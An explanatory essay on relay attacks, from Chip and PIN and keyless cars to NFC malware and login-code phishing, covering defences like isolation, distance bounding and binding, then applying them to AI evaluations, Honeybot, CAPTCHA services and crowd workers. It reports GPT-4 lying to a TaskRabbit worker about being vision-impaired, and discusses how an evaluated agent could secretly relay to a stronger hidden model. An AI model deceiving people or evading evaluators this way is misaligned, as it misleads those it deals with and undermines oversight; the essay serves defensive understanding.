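Twenty years after the mafia fraud appeared in print, two Cambridge researchers carried it out with real bank cards. Their paper, *Keep your enemies close* (Drimer and Murdoch, 2007), is about Chip and PIN, the British version of the international EMV card system. An EMV card uses a secret key to authenticate the details of each purchase. By checking the result, the bank can tell that the genuine card took part and that somebody entered the right PIN, but not where the card was.

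Drimer and Murdoch kept the restaurant and the jeweller in their poster. The diner thinks she is paying $20 for a meal, but her card is charged $2,000 for a diamond ring and nothing for the meal. The waiter's terminal looks ordinary, but a laptop behind the counter controls it. The accomplice at the jeweller's has a counterfeit card connected by a hidden wire to a laptop in a backpack.

Banks use the PIN to connect the card to its owner, but the diner types it into the false terminal, so the gang can relay it along with everything else. In Drimer and Murdoch's portable version, a synthetic voice read the PIN to the accomplice through a headset. The researchers also made their false terminal play Tetris to show that they controlled it completely. Customers had little chance of spotting a false terminal, since Visa alone had approved 304 designs by May 2007.

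They first tested the relay on a handheld reader for online banking, where it worked reliably even after they added three seconds of delay to each exchange. In three seconds, a radio signal could travel 450,000 kilometres and back, farther than the Moon. They then took the portable equipment to a shop with a live terminal and completed a purchase with the consent of the merchant and the cardholder. The BBC programme *Watchdog* broadcast a demonstration in February 2007.

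This proved that the attack was possible, but the British payments association told the researchers that it knew of no cases of criminals using it. Drimer and Murdoch thought this was because thieves had easier methods, such as stealing cards from the post, and expected them to turn to relays as banks blocked those methods.

### Keyless cars

A car with passive keyless entry unlocks when its owner approaches with the key in a pocket, and starts when the key is inside. The car sends a weak radio signal that normally reaches only a metre or two. A key that receives the signal answers the car's challenge with a stronger signal, which can travel up to 100 metres. If the answer is correct, the car treats the key as nearby.

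Francillon, Danev and Capkun (2011), in *Relay Attacks on Passive Keyless Entry and Start Systems in Modern Cars*, extended the car's weak signal with two antennas, one beside the car and one near the key. They connected the antennas by cable in some tests and by radio in others. They didn't have to relay the key's answer, because it was strong enough to reach the car by itself.

The researchers tested ten systems from eight manufacturers, including one that drivers could buy separately and fit to a car. All ten were vulnerable. They opened and started cars with the key up to 50 metres away and out of sight, using equipment that cost between $100 and $1,000. On some models the antenna could wake a key from as far as 8 metres, so a thief wouldn't have to pass right next to the owner. In one test they reached a key inside a closed building through a window.

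Stronger encryption would not have stopped their relay, which passed on the radio waves themselves with almost no delay. Over 30 metres, the wireless version added about 0.12 microseconds (millionths of a second). The cars tolerated far longer delays, from 35 microseconds in the strictest model to at least 10,000 in the most lenient. A maker could not easily have tightened the limit enough to block the relay, because even the steadiest key's response time varied by 11 microseconds from one use to the next, about 90 times the delay the relay added.

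Francillon and colleagues trace the weakness to an assumption that a car that can communicate with its key must be close to it, which holds unless someone is trying to defeat it. None of the cars stopped its engine when the key went out of range, since a sudden stop could be dangerous, so a thief could drive away. Any log the car kept would show that the owner's key had opened the door, and the owner would struggle to prove otherwise. One volunteer asked the researchers to test his car because somebody had recently stolen a similar one from him, although that alone doesn't show how the thief did it.

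*SoK* (2025), a survey of keyless-entry systems and attacks on them, lists relays among the old attacks for which researchers and manufacturers still need to find workable solutions.

### Contactless cards and stolen cash

Criminals eventually took up payment relays, once smartphones had made the special hardware unnecessary. Contactless cards and many phones use near-field communication (NFC), a radio link that works over a few centimetres. A phone with NFC can read a card, and an Android phone can also imitate one. With suitable software, one phone can replace the waiter's false terminal and another can replace the accomplice's wired card.

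Ratajczak (2025), in *Analysis of NGate malware campaign (NFC relay)*, describes a fraud of this kind against customers of Polish banks. The criminals persuade the victim to install a malicious app, for example with a message about a security problem. The victim's phone then relays the card's signals to a device that an accomplice holds against a cash machine, while the card stays with the victim.

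The Dutch police's *Twee verdachten aangehouden in onderzoek naar nieuwe vorm van bankhelpdeskfraude* (2026) describes a gang that took about €380,000 from some 170 people, or over €2,200 each, in the three weeks during which investigators could observe its servers. Victims got a call in which an AI-generated voice warned them of suspicious activity on their account. A false bank employee then came on the line and told them to install an app and hold their bank card against the phone, supposedly to block the card. An accomplice was already waiting at a cash machine. Many of the victims were in their twenties and thirties.

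The police arrested two suspected organisers on 6 October 2026. The police had chosen not to focus on the people collecting the cash, whom a gang can easily replace.

Security companies have reported steep growth in NFC malware. Kaspersky (2026) blocked 35,600 attacks by such malware on Android phones from January to April 2026, nearly three times the roughly 12,300 in the same months of 2025. ESET's (2025) figures for June to November 2025 also show an increase, which CIR Magazine's *Warning as AI-driven attacks and NFC threats on the rise* gives as 87%. Zimperium had found more than 760 malicious apps of this type by October 2025, according to ThaiCERT's *Android Users Warned of New "NFC Relay" Malware That Fakes Tap-to-Pay Transactions* (2025). Recorded Future (2026) called NFC malware the most notable trend in mobile malware in the first half of 2026.

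These companies sell protection against such malware, and they count what their own products detect. Their figures are better evidence of a rise in attempts than of the amount stolen. The Dutch figures do measure losses, but only for one gang over three weeks.

Kaspersky also describes a newer "reverse" scheme, which it thinks is now more common. The victim installs an app that makes their phone appear to a cash machine as the criminals' card. The victim then deposits money, supposedly into a safe account, and it goes to the criminals. As in the terrorist fraud, the cardholder takes part willingly, but here the cardholder is a criminal and the person at the machine is the one being robbed. Banks find these payments hard to distinguish from ordinary deposits because the victim makes them in person.

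### Phishing sites that forward login codes

Many online services ask for a password and a second proof of identity, often a short code from an app or a text message. The code works only once and soon expires, so it prevents a replay, but like a nonce, it doesn't prevent a live relay.

In an adversary-in-the-middle attack, the victim follows a link in an email to a site that sits between the victim and the genuine service. The site forwards the victim's password to the service, which asks for a code. The victim enters the code, and the site forwards that too. The service then accepts the login and issues a session token, a piece of data that keeps a browser signed in, and the attacker keeps a copy of it. Microsoft's *Breaking the code* (2026) explains that the stolen token can give the attacker immediate access to the account, even though the victim completed the second check correctly.

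A login relay gives the attacker a reusable token. The service checks the user carefully once, at login, and then accepts the token from whoever holds it, so the attacker can keep using the account until the token expires or the service cancels it. After a Fiat-Shamir relay, the gang has only worthless numbers and must find the diner again for its next purchase.

Criminals can rent the necessary software. The largest such service, Tycoon 2FA, had been active since at least 2023 and supplied imitation login pages and tools to capture codes as victims typed them. Microsoft's *Defending the gates* (2026) reports that by mid-2025 the service accounted for about 62% of the phishing attempts that Microsoft blocked, with more than 30 million emails in a single month. Most of the emails evidently failed, but Microsoft links the service to an estimated 96,000 victims worldwide.

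In March 2026 Microsoft seized 330 of Tycoon 2FA's web domains under a US court order, while police in six European countries took further action against the service's infrastructure. Microsoft's *Email threat landscape* (2026) reports that messages linked to Tycoon 2FA fell from an average of 15.1 million a month in the second half of 2025 to 1.2 million in June 2026. No single service had replaced it on a comparable scale by then.

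Attackers continued to use the technique after the seizure. Okta's *Tycoon 2FA phishing actors disperse, branch into new attacks* (2026) found that the service's former customers were moving to other methods. Between 14 and 16 April, about six weeks after the seizure, one campaign sent false accusations of workplace misconduct to more than 35,000 people at over 13,000 organisations, according to Expert Insights' *Microsoft Flags Code-of-Conduct Phishing Campaign Targeting 35,000 Users Across 26 Countries* (2026). Recipients who followed all the instructions reached a genuine sign-in process, which the attackers relayed.

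## Isolation, timing and binding as defences

Cryptography alone cannot stop a relay. Alkassar, Stüble and Sadeghi, in *Secure Object Identification*, credit this observation to Thomas Beth and Yvo Desmedt. They add that some cryptographers responded by defining a protocol as secure if the only way to cheat it is to forward every message. That definition may be sensible for studying the mathematics, but a relay can still defeat a protocol that meets it.

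A working defence has to establish more than possession of the secret. The examiner can isolate the candidate from everyone else, or check that a reply came back too fast to have travelled far. Alternatively, the key holder's equipment can identify the examiner and produce an answer that only that examiner will accept.

### Shutting the card in a cage

A Faraday cage is a metal enclosure that blocks radio waves. Bengio and colleagues proposed using one to prevent relays:

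1. The customer activates the card, perhaps with a PIN, and hands it to the shopkeeper.
2. The shopkeeper puts it in a box with the equipment that will question it. Closing the door turns the box into a Faraday cage.
3. The card and the equipment go through the protocol inside the box.
4. When a timer shows that the protocol is over, the shopkeeper opens the door, sees whether the card passed, and returns it.

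If the jeweller has such a box, the gang's fake card is inside it when the challenges come, and nobody can send it the answers. The gang owns the restaurant and can use a sham box with a radio transmitter to collect correct answers from the diner's card, but it cannot get them into the jeweller's box. The jeweller is therefore safe even if every other shop in town is dishonest.

The diner is less protected, because the gang can still buy a diamond in the diner's name if the jeweller has no cage, however solid the restaurant's box looks. A cage protects the examiner who owns it, but a cardholder can be defrauded through any shop that accepts the card without using one.

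The cage also stops terrorist fraud, because a willing helper can't communicate with the card either. It doesn't stop help given beforehand. If the helper has copied the secret into the traveller's card, or has lent the traveller a card, everything the traveller needs is already inside the cage.

A real cage has to block more than radio, because a card could also use other signals, such as ultrasound. Bengio and colleagues therefore refer to a fuller design that prevents, or at least detects, every known means of contact with the outside. They consider a hostile card that drills a hole in the box, and advise customers to run the protocol on the returned card in case the shopkeeper has swapped it.

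Cash machines already use isolation to check cards, according to Bussard and Bagga (2004), in *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge Protocols to Avoid Terrorist Fraud Attacks*. Of the earlier methods they compare, they credit only isolation with stopping terrorist fraud. But they find it inconvenient and hard to deploy, and the card cannot check the examiner's identity in return. Alkassar and colleagues object that the owner has to trust the machine that takes the card, and criminals have set up fake cash machines. Air forces also use challenges and responses to tell friends from enemies, but isolating an aircraft in a box is impractical.

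Alkassar and colleagues propose hiding the conversation by having the card and the examiner share a secret that determines which of many channels carries each bit. A relayer who doesn't know the sequence of channels, and can listen to only some of them, has to guess the bits sent over the others. Suppose each bit uses one of 100 channels and the relayer can cover 50. The relayer gets a bit right with probability ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾, and gets 20 bits right about once in 315 attempts. The scheme doesn't hinder a relayer who can forward all the channels at once, and a willing helper could reveal the sequence.

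### Exact clocks

Beth and Desmedt proposed measuring all transmission times precisely. In chess terms, suppose every player must answer exactly 60 seconds after receiving a move. Anna moves, and the beginner takes five seconds to carry her move to Boris. Boris answers exactly 60 seconds later, and the beginner takes another five seconds to get back to Anna. She receives the reply after 70 seconds instead of 60, so she knows something is wrong. The beginner can't make up the lost ten seconds, because Boris is following the same rule.

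A radio signal is much faster than a person walking between boards, but it can't travel faster than light, which covers about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second). A precise enough clock can therefore, in principle, detect a radio relay too. But computers don't always take the same time over a calculation, and the variation can easily exceed the delay the relay adds. For this reason, Alkassar and colleagues consider the method impractical for many applications.

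### Distance bounding

Stefan Brands and David Chaum found a way around this in 1993. Their distance-bounding protocol does all the slow calculation before or after the timed part, in which the card only has to send back single bits. The examiner can then put an upper limit on the card's distance:

*d* ≤ *c* × (*t* − *t*ₚ) / 2

Here *c* is the speed of light, *t* is the time from sending a challenge to receiving the reply, and *t*ₚ is the time the card needs to produce the reply. We divide by two because the signal travels to the card and back. If the reply arrives 60 nanoseconds after the challenge is sent and the card needs 40 of them to produce it, the card is at most 3 metres away.

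Each nanosecond of uncertainty about *t*ₚ adds 15 centimetres to the limit, each microsecond 150 metres, and each millisecond 150 kilometres. The steadiest car key that Francillon and colleagues tested varied by 11 microseconds, which corresponds to 1,650 metres.

Sound would be much easier to time than light because it travels about a million times more slowly, but a relayer could easily send the messages faster by radio.

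Hancke and Kuhn (2005), in *An RFID Distance Bounding Protocol*, describe the basic Brands-Chaum protocol, which goes like this:

1. The examiner picks *n* random challenge bits, and the card picks *n* random reply bits.
2. The examiner sends the first challenge bit. The card immediately sends back its first reply bit, and the examiner notes how long this took.
3. They do the same with each of the remaining bits.
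4. The card signs the full list of challenges and replies with its secret key and sends the signature.
5. The examiner accepts if the signature is correct and every reply came back in time.

A relayer standing next to the examiner, with the real card far away, cannot wait for the card's replies. The relayer can make up the reply bits, but the card's signature will cover the card's own random bits, so every guess must be correct. Alternatively, the relayer can get the replies early by sending the card guessed challenges. The replies will then be right, but the signature will cover the guessed challenges, so it passes only if they all match the examiner's real ones. Either way, the chance of success is ½ per round, or (½)^*n* over *n* rounds. For 20 rounds, that is about one in a million, the same as an impostor's chance against the Fiat-Shamir protocol.

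The basic version assumes the card itself is honest. Its replies don't depend on the challenges, so a dishonest card could send them early and appear closer than it is. In a second version, the card first commits to a secret string of bits. Each reply is 0 if the challenge equals the next secret bit and 1 if it doesn't. For example, with secret bits 0110 and challenges 1100, the replies are 1010. The card can't work out a reply until the challenge arrives, and the commitment stops it from changing the secret bits afterwards.

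### A protocol for cheap cards

Hancke and Kuhn designed a protocol for contactless cards that have no battery and little computing power. Such a card may need several milliseconds for a cryptographic calculation, but the timing can vary by only tens of nanoseconds. The protocol therefore finishes the cryptography before the timing starts, and it doesn't need a signature at the end.

The examiner first sends a nonce. The card and the examiner each combine it with a secret key they share, which gives them the same two lists of *n* bits. The examiner then sends random challenge bits one at a time. A challenge of 0 asks for the next bit from the first list, and a challenge of 1 asks for the next bit from the second. The card sends the bit and permanently discards the one from the other list. Hancke and Kuhn give an example with eight rounds:

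| Round | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First list | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Second list | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Challenge | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Reply | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A relayer can again send guessed challenges to the distant card early. Half the time the guess is right, and the relayer has the correct reply ready. When the guess is wrong, the card has already discarded the bit the relayer needs, so the relayer sends a random bit, which is correct half the time. The chance of passing a round is therefore ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾.

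Over 20 rounds of Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, the relayer succeeds with probability (¾)²⁰, or about 1 in 315, against less than one in a million for Brands and Chaum's. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol needs 49 rounds to match that. Since each round exchanges only two bits, the extra rounds are a small burden for avoiding the signature. Hancke and Kuhn suggest using at least 80 rounds anyway, and at 80 the relayer's chance is about 1 in 10 billion.

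The relayer must not be able to question the card twice with the same nonce, because sending the opposite challenges the second time would reveal both lists. Some cards take their clock signal from the reader, so a false reader could try to run the card at double speed and question it twice in the time available. Hancke and Kuhn suggest either limiting the card's clock speed or having the card add a nonce of its own.

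The radio hardware was a bigger obstacle. Ordinary contactless cards transmit data too slowly to show precisely when a bit arrived. For a common standard, Hancke and Kuhn put the distance resolution at about a kilometre. Their design therefore needs a second kind of radio that sends very short pulses.

### Willing helpers and borrowed locations

Neither protocol stops the terrorist fraud. With Hancke and Kuhn's protocol, a distant helper can use the nonce to work out both lists, which total only 40 bits for 20 rounds, and radio them to an accomplice next to the examiner. The accomplice can then answer every challenge instantly, but can't reuse the lists because the examiner will send a new nonce next time. With the basic Brands-Chaum protocol, the helper tells the accomplice the reply bits in advance, learns the challenges afterwards, and signs everything, which works because the examiner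 doesn't time the signature.

Bussard and Bagga's protocol deters such help by requiring the helper to give away the card's private key. It splits the key into two numbers, and anyone who has both can calculate the key. A simple version would split a key of 1,000 into 377 and 623. In each timed round, the examiner asks for one binary digit from one of the two numbers, so the examiner never learns enough to work out the key. An accomplice needs both numbers to be ready for every challenge, so the helper would have to provide both. Further steps prove to the examiner that the two numbers come from the registered key.

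Bultel, Gambs and colleagues use a milder penalty in *A Prover-Anonymous and Terrorist-Fraud Resistant Distance-Bounding Protocol*. Helping once gives the accomplice a key they can reuse in later sessions, but not the helper's permanent key. This is meant to deter someone who would lend a friend a monthly travel pass for one trip but wouldn't want the friend to use it whenever they liked.

Both schemes work by deterrence, so they fail if the helper doesn't mind giving up the key. Tamper-proof hardware might prevent the helper from accessing the key. But Bultel and colleagues point out that a phone may have to store the timed replies in its less protected network hardware to send them fast enough.

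Distance-bounding protocols have also proved difficult to get right. Bultel and colleagues cite a survey of 42 such protocols published between 1993 and 2015, of which only nine were still unbroken.

*Distance Hijacking Attacks on Distance Bounding Protocols* (Cremers, Rasmussen and Čapkun, 2017) describes a fraud that the designers of many of these protocols had overlooked. Suppose an employee at home wants to appear to be at the office, where a colleague's badge is near the reader. The employee lets the colleague's badge answer the timed challenges, then replaces its final signature with one made with the employee's own key. The signature is genuine and the replies did come from nearby, but they came from the colleague's badge, not the employee's.

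The employee in this case is who they claim to be and lies only about their location, using the colleague's. Cremers and colleagues list three forms of Brands and Chaum's protocol, all of them vulnerable. Hancke and Kuhn's protocol is not on the list, but it too becomes vulnerable if another distance-bounding protocol is in use in the same place. Cremers and colleagues' remedies for the Brands-Chaum family require no extra messages or cryptographic operations.

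### Binding an answer to one examiner

The parties can make an answer useless to anyone except the intended examiner, rather than measure where it came from. In June 2001 Dimitrios Petropoulos suggested on a cryptography mailing list that examiners sign their challenges. In the restaurant fraud, the diner's card would detect the jeweller's signature on a challenge that should have come from the restaurant, and would not answer.

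Branchaud (2001), in *Zero Knowledge Identity Proofs*, found a gap in this defence. The gang could remove the jeweller's signature and have the restaurant sign the same challenge, and the card's answer would still be correct for the jeweller. Branchaud corrects this by having the card sign the challenge together with the examiner's signature, so the jeweller will find the restaurant's signature inside the answer and reject it.

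This defence works only if the card has the identity of the examiner it should be answering. If it will answer any registered shop, the gang can relay the jeweller's signed challenges unchanged. The signed answer also leaves lasting evidence of where the diner has been, which a zero-knowledge proof would not.

Web browsers are better placed because they can check the address of the site they have connected to. FIDO2, a set of specifications for login devices such as security keys and phones, uses this address. W3C's *Web Authentication* (2026), the related standard for browsers, restricts each login key to the site that registered it, and the browser and the device enforce this together.

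Suppose a customer has registered a key at bank.example and a phishing email leads them to bank-login.example. The false site can fetch a genuine challenge from the bank and pass it to the customer's browser. But the browser asks the device for a key belonging to bank-login.example, and there isn't one. The attacker gets no response to forward, even if the customer is fooled. NIST defines phishing resistance as protection of this kind that works "without relying on the vigilance of the claimant". Codes that people type by hand don't qualify, because nothing in such a code ties it to a particular session.

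NIST calls this method verifier name binding. Its weak point is the certificate by which a site proves its address. If an attacker obtains a certificate for bank.example and diverts the customer's traffic, the browser will accept the attacker's site as the bank's. Channel binding also protects against this attack. The customer's device signs an identifier unique to the encrypted connection. The attacker has one connection to the customer and another to the bank, so a signature made for the first won't be valid on the second. NIST considers channel binding more secure but accepts both methods.

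A phone can also approve a login on a nearby computer, usually after the user scans a QR code on the screen. Without a further check, an attacker could start a login on their own computer and send the code to a victim. The phone and the computer must therefore make contact by short-range radio. NIST allows a range of up to 240 metres, the most it expects from Bluetooth. This check is looser than distance bounding because it relies on a radio link's normal range, which Francillon and colleagues used antennas to extend for car keys.

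Binding protects key holders from having their answers misused, but it doesn't stop key holders who want to help a relayer. They can run a modified browser that gives a false address, or log in themselves and pass on the session token.

### Sealed halves and chess by message

*How to Expose an Eavesdropper* (Rivest and Shamir, 1984) imagines two executives, Alice and Bob, who want to talk over a scrambled telephone line. They have never exchanged keys, don't trust anyone to vouch for them, and know only each other's voices. Each has a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a message that only the key's owner can read. When Alice and Bob exchange public keys, an eavesdropper in the middle can give each of them his own key instead. He can then read every message and re-encrypt it for the other person, and neither will notice.

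Their interlock protocol makes this difficult:

1. Alice encrypts her message and sends Bob half of the result.
2. Bob encrypts his message and sends Alice half of the result.
3. Alice sends her second half.
4. Bob sends his second half.

The eavesdropper can't read half an encrypted message, but he has to send Bob something before Alice will release the rest. If he passes on Alice's half unchanged, Bob will get gibberish, because Alice used the wrong key. He therefore has to invent a message and send half of that. By the time he can read what Alice wrote, he can no longer change what he sent Bob.

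The eavesdropper could instead pass on every message one exchange late. Alice's question in the first exchange then reaches Bob in the second, he answers in the third, and she hears the answer in the fourth instead of the second. This delay is likely to arouse suspicion.

The protocol exposes the eavesdropper only if Alice can tell an invented message from a real one. Rivest and Shamir admit that this is a particular concern when both parties are machines. The protocol is also a bad way to exchange passwords, as Bellovin (2003) warned in the mailing-list thread *anonymous DH & MITM*. An eavesdropper who sends Alice an invented message gets her password in return, so discovering the attack afterwards does little to protect her.

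O'Whielacronx had asked in the same thread whether two anonymous chess players could stop someone in the middle from copying their moves and taking the credit. The interlock protocol would work for games where both sides move at once, such as the card game War. O'Whielacronx thought the essential step was that each side commits to a move before seeing the other's, and that sending half a message at a time was incidental. A sealed move would work equally well if the seal also covered the sender's public key, so that the relayer couldn't pass it on as his own. But chess players take turns, so Boris can't choose a reply until he has seen Anna's move.

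A contributor called bear suggested that the player waiting to move should send a dummy message, so that both sides always have something to exchange. Benja Fallenstein replied that the beginner could invent the dummies. In bear's next version, each message carries a number from a chain that only its sender can continue, which proves that all the messages came from the same source. Fallenstein showed that this fails too. The beginner keeps a separate chain for each board, sends Anna a dummy in exchange for her move, and then plays that move against Boris. Each master correctly concludes that all the messages came from one opponent, but that opponent is the beginner, who is relaying the other master's moves.

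In the end bear conceded that timing was necessary and proposed gaps of 30 to 45 seconds between messages. In bear's timetable, the beginner can read Anna's move after 90 seconds, but Boris doesn't have all of it until 150 seconds. Anna stops waiting for a reply after 135 seconds, so the beginner has to choose a move unaided. Rivest and Shamir had reached the same conclusion in 1984, writing that when two parties take turns, the only way to detect someone in the middle is to time the answers.

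### When the answers take seconds or minutes

A language model usually needs seconds to answer a question, and an agent may work on a task for minutes or hours. The time also varies with the length of the answer and how busy the machines are. If an examiner's estimate of this time is uncertain by one second, the distance formula can only place the answerer within 150,000 kilometres, almost four times the Earth's circumference. At the speed of light, a round trip to the far side of the world takes about 0.13 seconds. Real networks are slower, but the delay is still too small to distinguish from ordinary variation in response time.

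Shorter questions don't prevent relaying, because a question that tests skill has to leave time for thinking, and a relayer can use that time to consult an expert. Distance bounding avoids this problem because the card prepares its replies before the clock starts and has nothing to work out during the timed part.

Beth and Desmedt's exact clocks don't help much either. The 60-second rule catches the chess copier because Boris also has to wait 60 seconds, but a strong model acting as the expert doesn't have to wait. If it answers in 20 seconds, the relayer has 40 seconds to carry messages and can then wait for the deadline. Timing may still provide a clue, for instance if a small model that normally answers in two seconds takes 20 on the hard questions. But honest models also take longer on hard questions, and a relayer can hide the pattern by delaying every answer.

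Isolation stops a relay no matter how fast the relay is. An evaluator who runs the model and its scaffold on a machine with no outside connection knows that the answers came from something inside that machine, even if other evaluators are careless. The evaluator still has to check what is inside, because a stronger model could be hidden among the agent's files.

Getting the candidate into an isolated environment is also difficult. A company that offers its model only through an API may not want to hand it over. If the company runs the test on its own machines, the evaluator has to trust the company to isolate the model. Some tasks also need the internet, and any connection the evaluator allows for them could carry a relay.

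Binding doesn't depend on speed either, but it protects an essay or a program less well than a login, because an agent can remove the expert's signature from the work without making it worse, while a login response is worthless without its cryptography. The examiner therefore has to require the candidate's signature, which proves little if the agent controls the signing key and can sign the expert's answer itself. Only a key that the agent cannot use freely, such as one locked in hardware that signs only a particular model's output, would show where the answer came from.

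Binding is more useful to someone who buys access to a well-known model from a reseller, because the reseller doesn't have the model maker's key. The maker could sign each answer together with the customer's question and a nonce the customer chose. A reseller who served a cheaper model could not forge that signature, and could get one only by sending the question to the maker, which is what the customer was paying for. The customer would still have to trust the maker about which of its own models had answered.

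## Programs that pass for people by relaying people

A program called Honeybot held more than 5,000 conversations with strangers in internet chat rooms while writing almost none of the messages itself. It found two people willing to chat and passed each one's messages to the other. Lauinger, Pankakoski and colleagues (2010), in *Honeybot, Your Man in the Middle for Automated Social Engineering*, used it to test whether people would click on links that a program inserted into a human conversation.

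Honeybot ran on Internet Relay Chat, where users can post on public channels or message each other privately. When Alice joined a channel, Honeybot sent her a greeting such as "hello, wanna chat?" If she answered, it forwarded her answer to Carl, a user it had picked at random, and sent his reply back to her. If Carl stayed silent for three minutes, it tried somebody else. As in the two-board chess trick, each person unknowingly supplied the skill that impressed the other.

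Exact copying would have failed as soon as Alice gave her name, so Honeybot replaced nicknames in both directions. It could also swap about 60 gendered words, so that if two men were talking, "I'm a gentleman" became "I'm a lady" and each man thought he had met a woman. The program held back messages containing email addresses, paused before its own lines as if typing, and never started a conversation with a channel's administrators.

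For comparison, the researchers also tested ordinary spam programs on the same three channels. The percentages are the share of people who saw a link and clicked on it:

| Method | Dating channel 1 | Dating channel 2 | General chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Link posted publicly | 1.7% | 1.7% | 0% |
| Link in an unexpected private message | 18.7% | 14.0% | 2.5% |
| Greeting, then a link in an automatic reply | 37.0% | 37.0% | 0% |
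| Honeybot | 60.1% | 51.7% | 18.0% |

The paper's headline click rate of 76.1% is for links that one user sent and Honeybot replaced with its own. It comes from only 46 links on one channel, and users clicked 35 of them.

Lauinger and colleagues inferred from users' behaviour whether they thought they were talking to a person, since they neither asked the users nor told them about the experiment. In an earlier study, people who had exchanged three messages with a conventional chatbot put the chance that it was a machine at 80%. Honeybot's conversations had a median of six human messages, or twelve with the gender swap switched on, and one in ten lasted over half an hour. The short chats are weak evidence, since people leave chat rooms for many reasons. The long ones are more convincing, particularly one in which two people exchanged 325 messages in two and a half hours.

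### What the judge in a Turing test can conclude

Suppose a machine in a Turing test secretly forwards the judge's questions to a hidden person and returns that person's answers. The judge is then comparing two people. If both come from the same population, the judge will pick out the machine half the time. Alan Turing predicted in 1950 that judges would one day be right no more than 70% of the time after five minutes of questioning, and a relay does better than that without any artificial intelligence.

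Honeybot's method of pairing two unsuspecting users would work less well in a formal test. In casual chat both users play the same role, so one user's greeting is a suitable reply to the other's. A judge in a test, however, asks questions and expects answers. If a machine connected two judges, each would receive questions from someone who also claimed to be the judge. The machine therefore needs a person who is willing to be questioned, or who thinks the questions are ordinary conversation.

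A judge who sees only the text can't rule out relaying, so the organiser has to isolate the machine during the test. Lauinger and colleagues point out that a chat server could look for the same message sent twice, but a relayer could reword it or connect users of two separate chat systems. Pauses don't reveal much either, because people also take time to reply. On the first dating channel, the median wait between Honeybot's greeting to one user and a reply from the second user was 44 seconds.

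### People who solve CAPTCHAs for programs

A CAPTCHA is a small Turing test with a computer as the judge. A website shows a distorted word or a set of pictures and lets the visitor in if the answer is right. Programs that couldn't read the pictures were soon set up to relay them to people. The program copies the picture to a solving service, a paid worker types the answer, and the program enters it on the website. Showing every visitor a new picture doesn't stop a live relay, just as a nonce doesn't.

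Marti Motoyama and colleagues at the University of California, San Diego, studied CAPTCHA-solving services in 2010 and found prices as low as about a dollar per thousand solutions. At that price, a spammer who wanted 100,000 email accounts would pay about $100 to get past the CAPTCHAs. CAPTCHAs can still deter abuse that earns less per attempt than the tenth of a cent a solution costs.

Workers at a solving service know they are selling answers to CAPTCHAs. A website could also get answers from its visitors without their knowledge, by showing them another site's CAPTCHA as if it were its own. The first arrangement corresponds to the terrorist fraud and the second to the mafia fraud.

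OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4 describes how researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, tested an early version of the model for dangerous abilities. The model messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The model replied that it was a person with a vision impairment, and the worker solved the CAPTCHA, knowing what the puzzle was but not that the answer was for a machine. The researchers gave the model a good deal of help, so the episode is better evidence that it could produce a plausible lie than that it could organise a relay alone.

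Programs now need human help less often. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, cite several studies in which language models got past CAPTCHAs and other checks meant to keep machines out of surveys.

### The Nate case

Investors can also be the examiners. Albert Saniger founded the shopping company Nate in about 2018. Nate promised that its app would buy an item from any online shop with one tap, using the company's own AI to choose the size, enter the address and pay. In April 2025, American prosecutors charged Saniger with one count of securities fraud and one of wire fraud, each carrying up to 20 years in prison.

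*Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, 2025) summarises the indictment. Prosecutors allege that Saniger raised more than $40 million after telling investors that the app worked "without human intervention" except in unusual cases. They say its automation rate was effectively zero and that hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand, with simple bots also doing some of the work from late 2021.

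An investor who tested the app by ordering shoes would have received them whether software or a person filled in the checkout form. The best evidence of which had done it was an internal dashboard that recorded the automation rate, but prosecutors say Saniger restricted access to it and called the figures a trade secret. The law firm Quinn Emanuel, in *The First Real Test*, adds the allegation that Nate prioritized investors' orders so that they would go smoothly. If so, the people most likely to be checking the app got an unrepresentative sample of its service.

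These are still allegations, and Saniger has pleaded not guilty. MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges* (2025) reports that the court released him in December 2025 on a $250,000 bond that lets him live in Spain. By mid-2026 the criminal case had not reached trial. The court had set a September deadline for pretrial motions and scheduled a status conference for 5 November 2026. A parallel civil case by the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US financial regulator, was moving more slowly because the commission first had to serve him with papers in Spain.

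Quinn Emanuel calls it the first case about false claims of AI to head for trial rather than a settlement. The underlying theory goes back to at least 2018, when the commission accused the blood-testing company Theranos of advertising its own analyser while running most samples on modified commercial machines.

### Crowd workers who hand in a model's text

Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for small payments, is named after an eighteenth-century chess-playing machine with a human player hidden inside. Jeff Bezos called the service "artificial artificial intelligence" because a customer sends a task to a computer and a person does it. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (2023) found in *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* that workers often passed tasks on to a language model.

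Researchers paid 44 workers a dollar per summary to summarise medical abstracts, and collected 46 different summaries. A commercial detector recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained their own detector for this task. It was 99% accurate on test examples. It labelled 21 of the workers' 46 summaries as machine-written, or 15 with a 98% confidence threshold, which gives the paper's estimate of 33–46%.

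Keystroke records supported the estimate. Workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the detector labelled all five as human. All 15 summaries that it was surest about involved pasting. But there were so few summaries that the margin of error on the lower estimate alone spans 20% to 45%. Summarising is also tedious for people and easy for a language model, so the result is weak evidence about other tasks.

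Later estimates vary widely. Xu and Malkin ran a five-minute survey about drones in July and August 2025 on Mechanical Turk and on Prolific, a rival popular with academics. They flagged 8% of the 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of the 49 on Mechanical Turk for admitting they used AI or repeatedly pasting in outside text in a suspicious pattern. They could not independently confirm who had used a model. Some workers may have claimed to use AI because they were clicking at random. Two-fifths of the Mechanical Turk group also had closely related internet addresses, which suggests that some were working together or were the same person.

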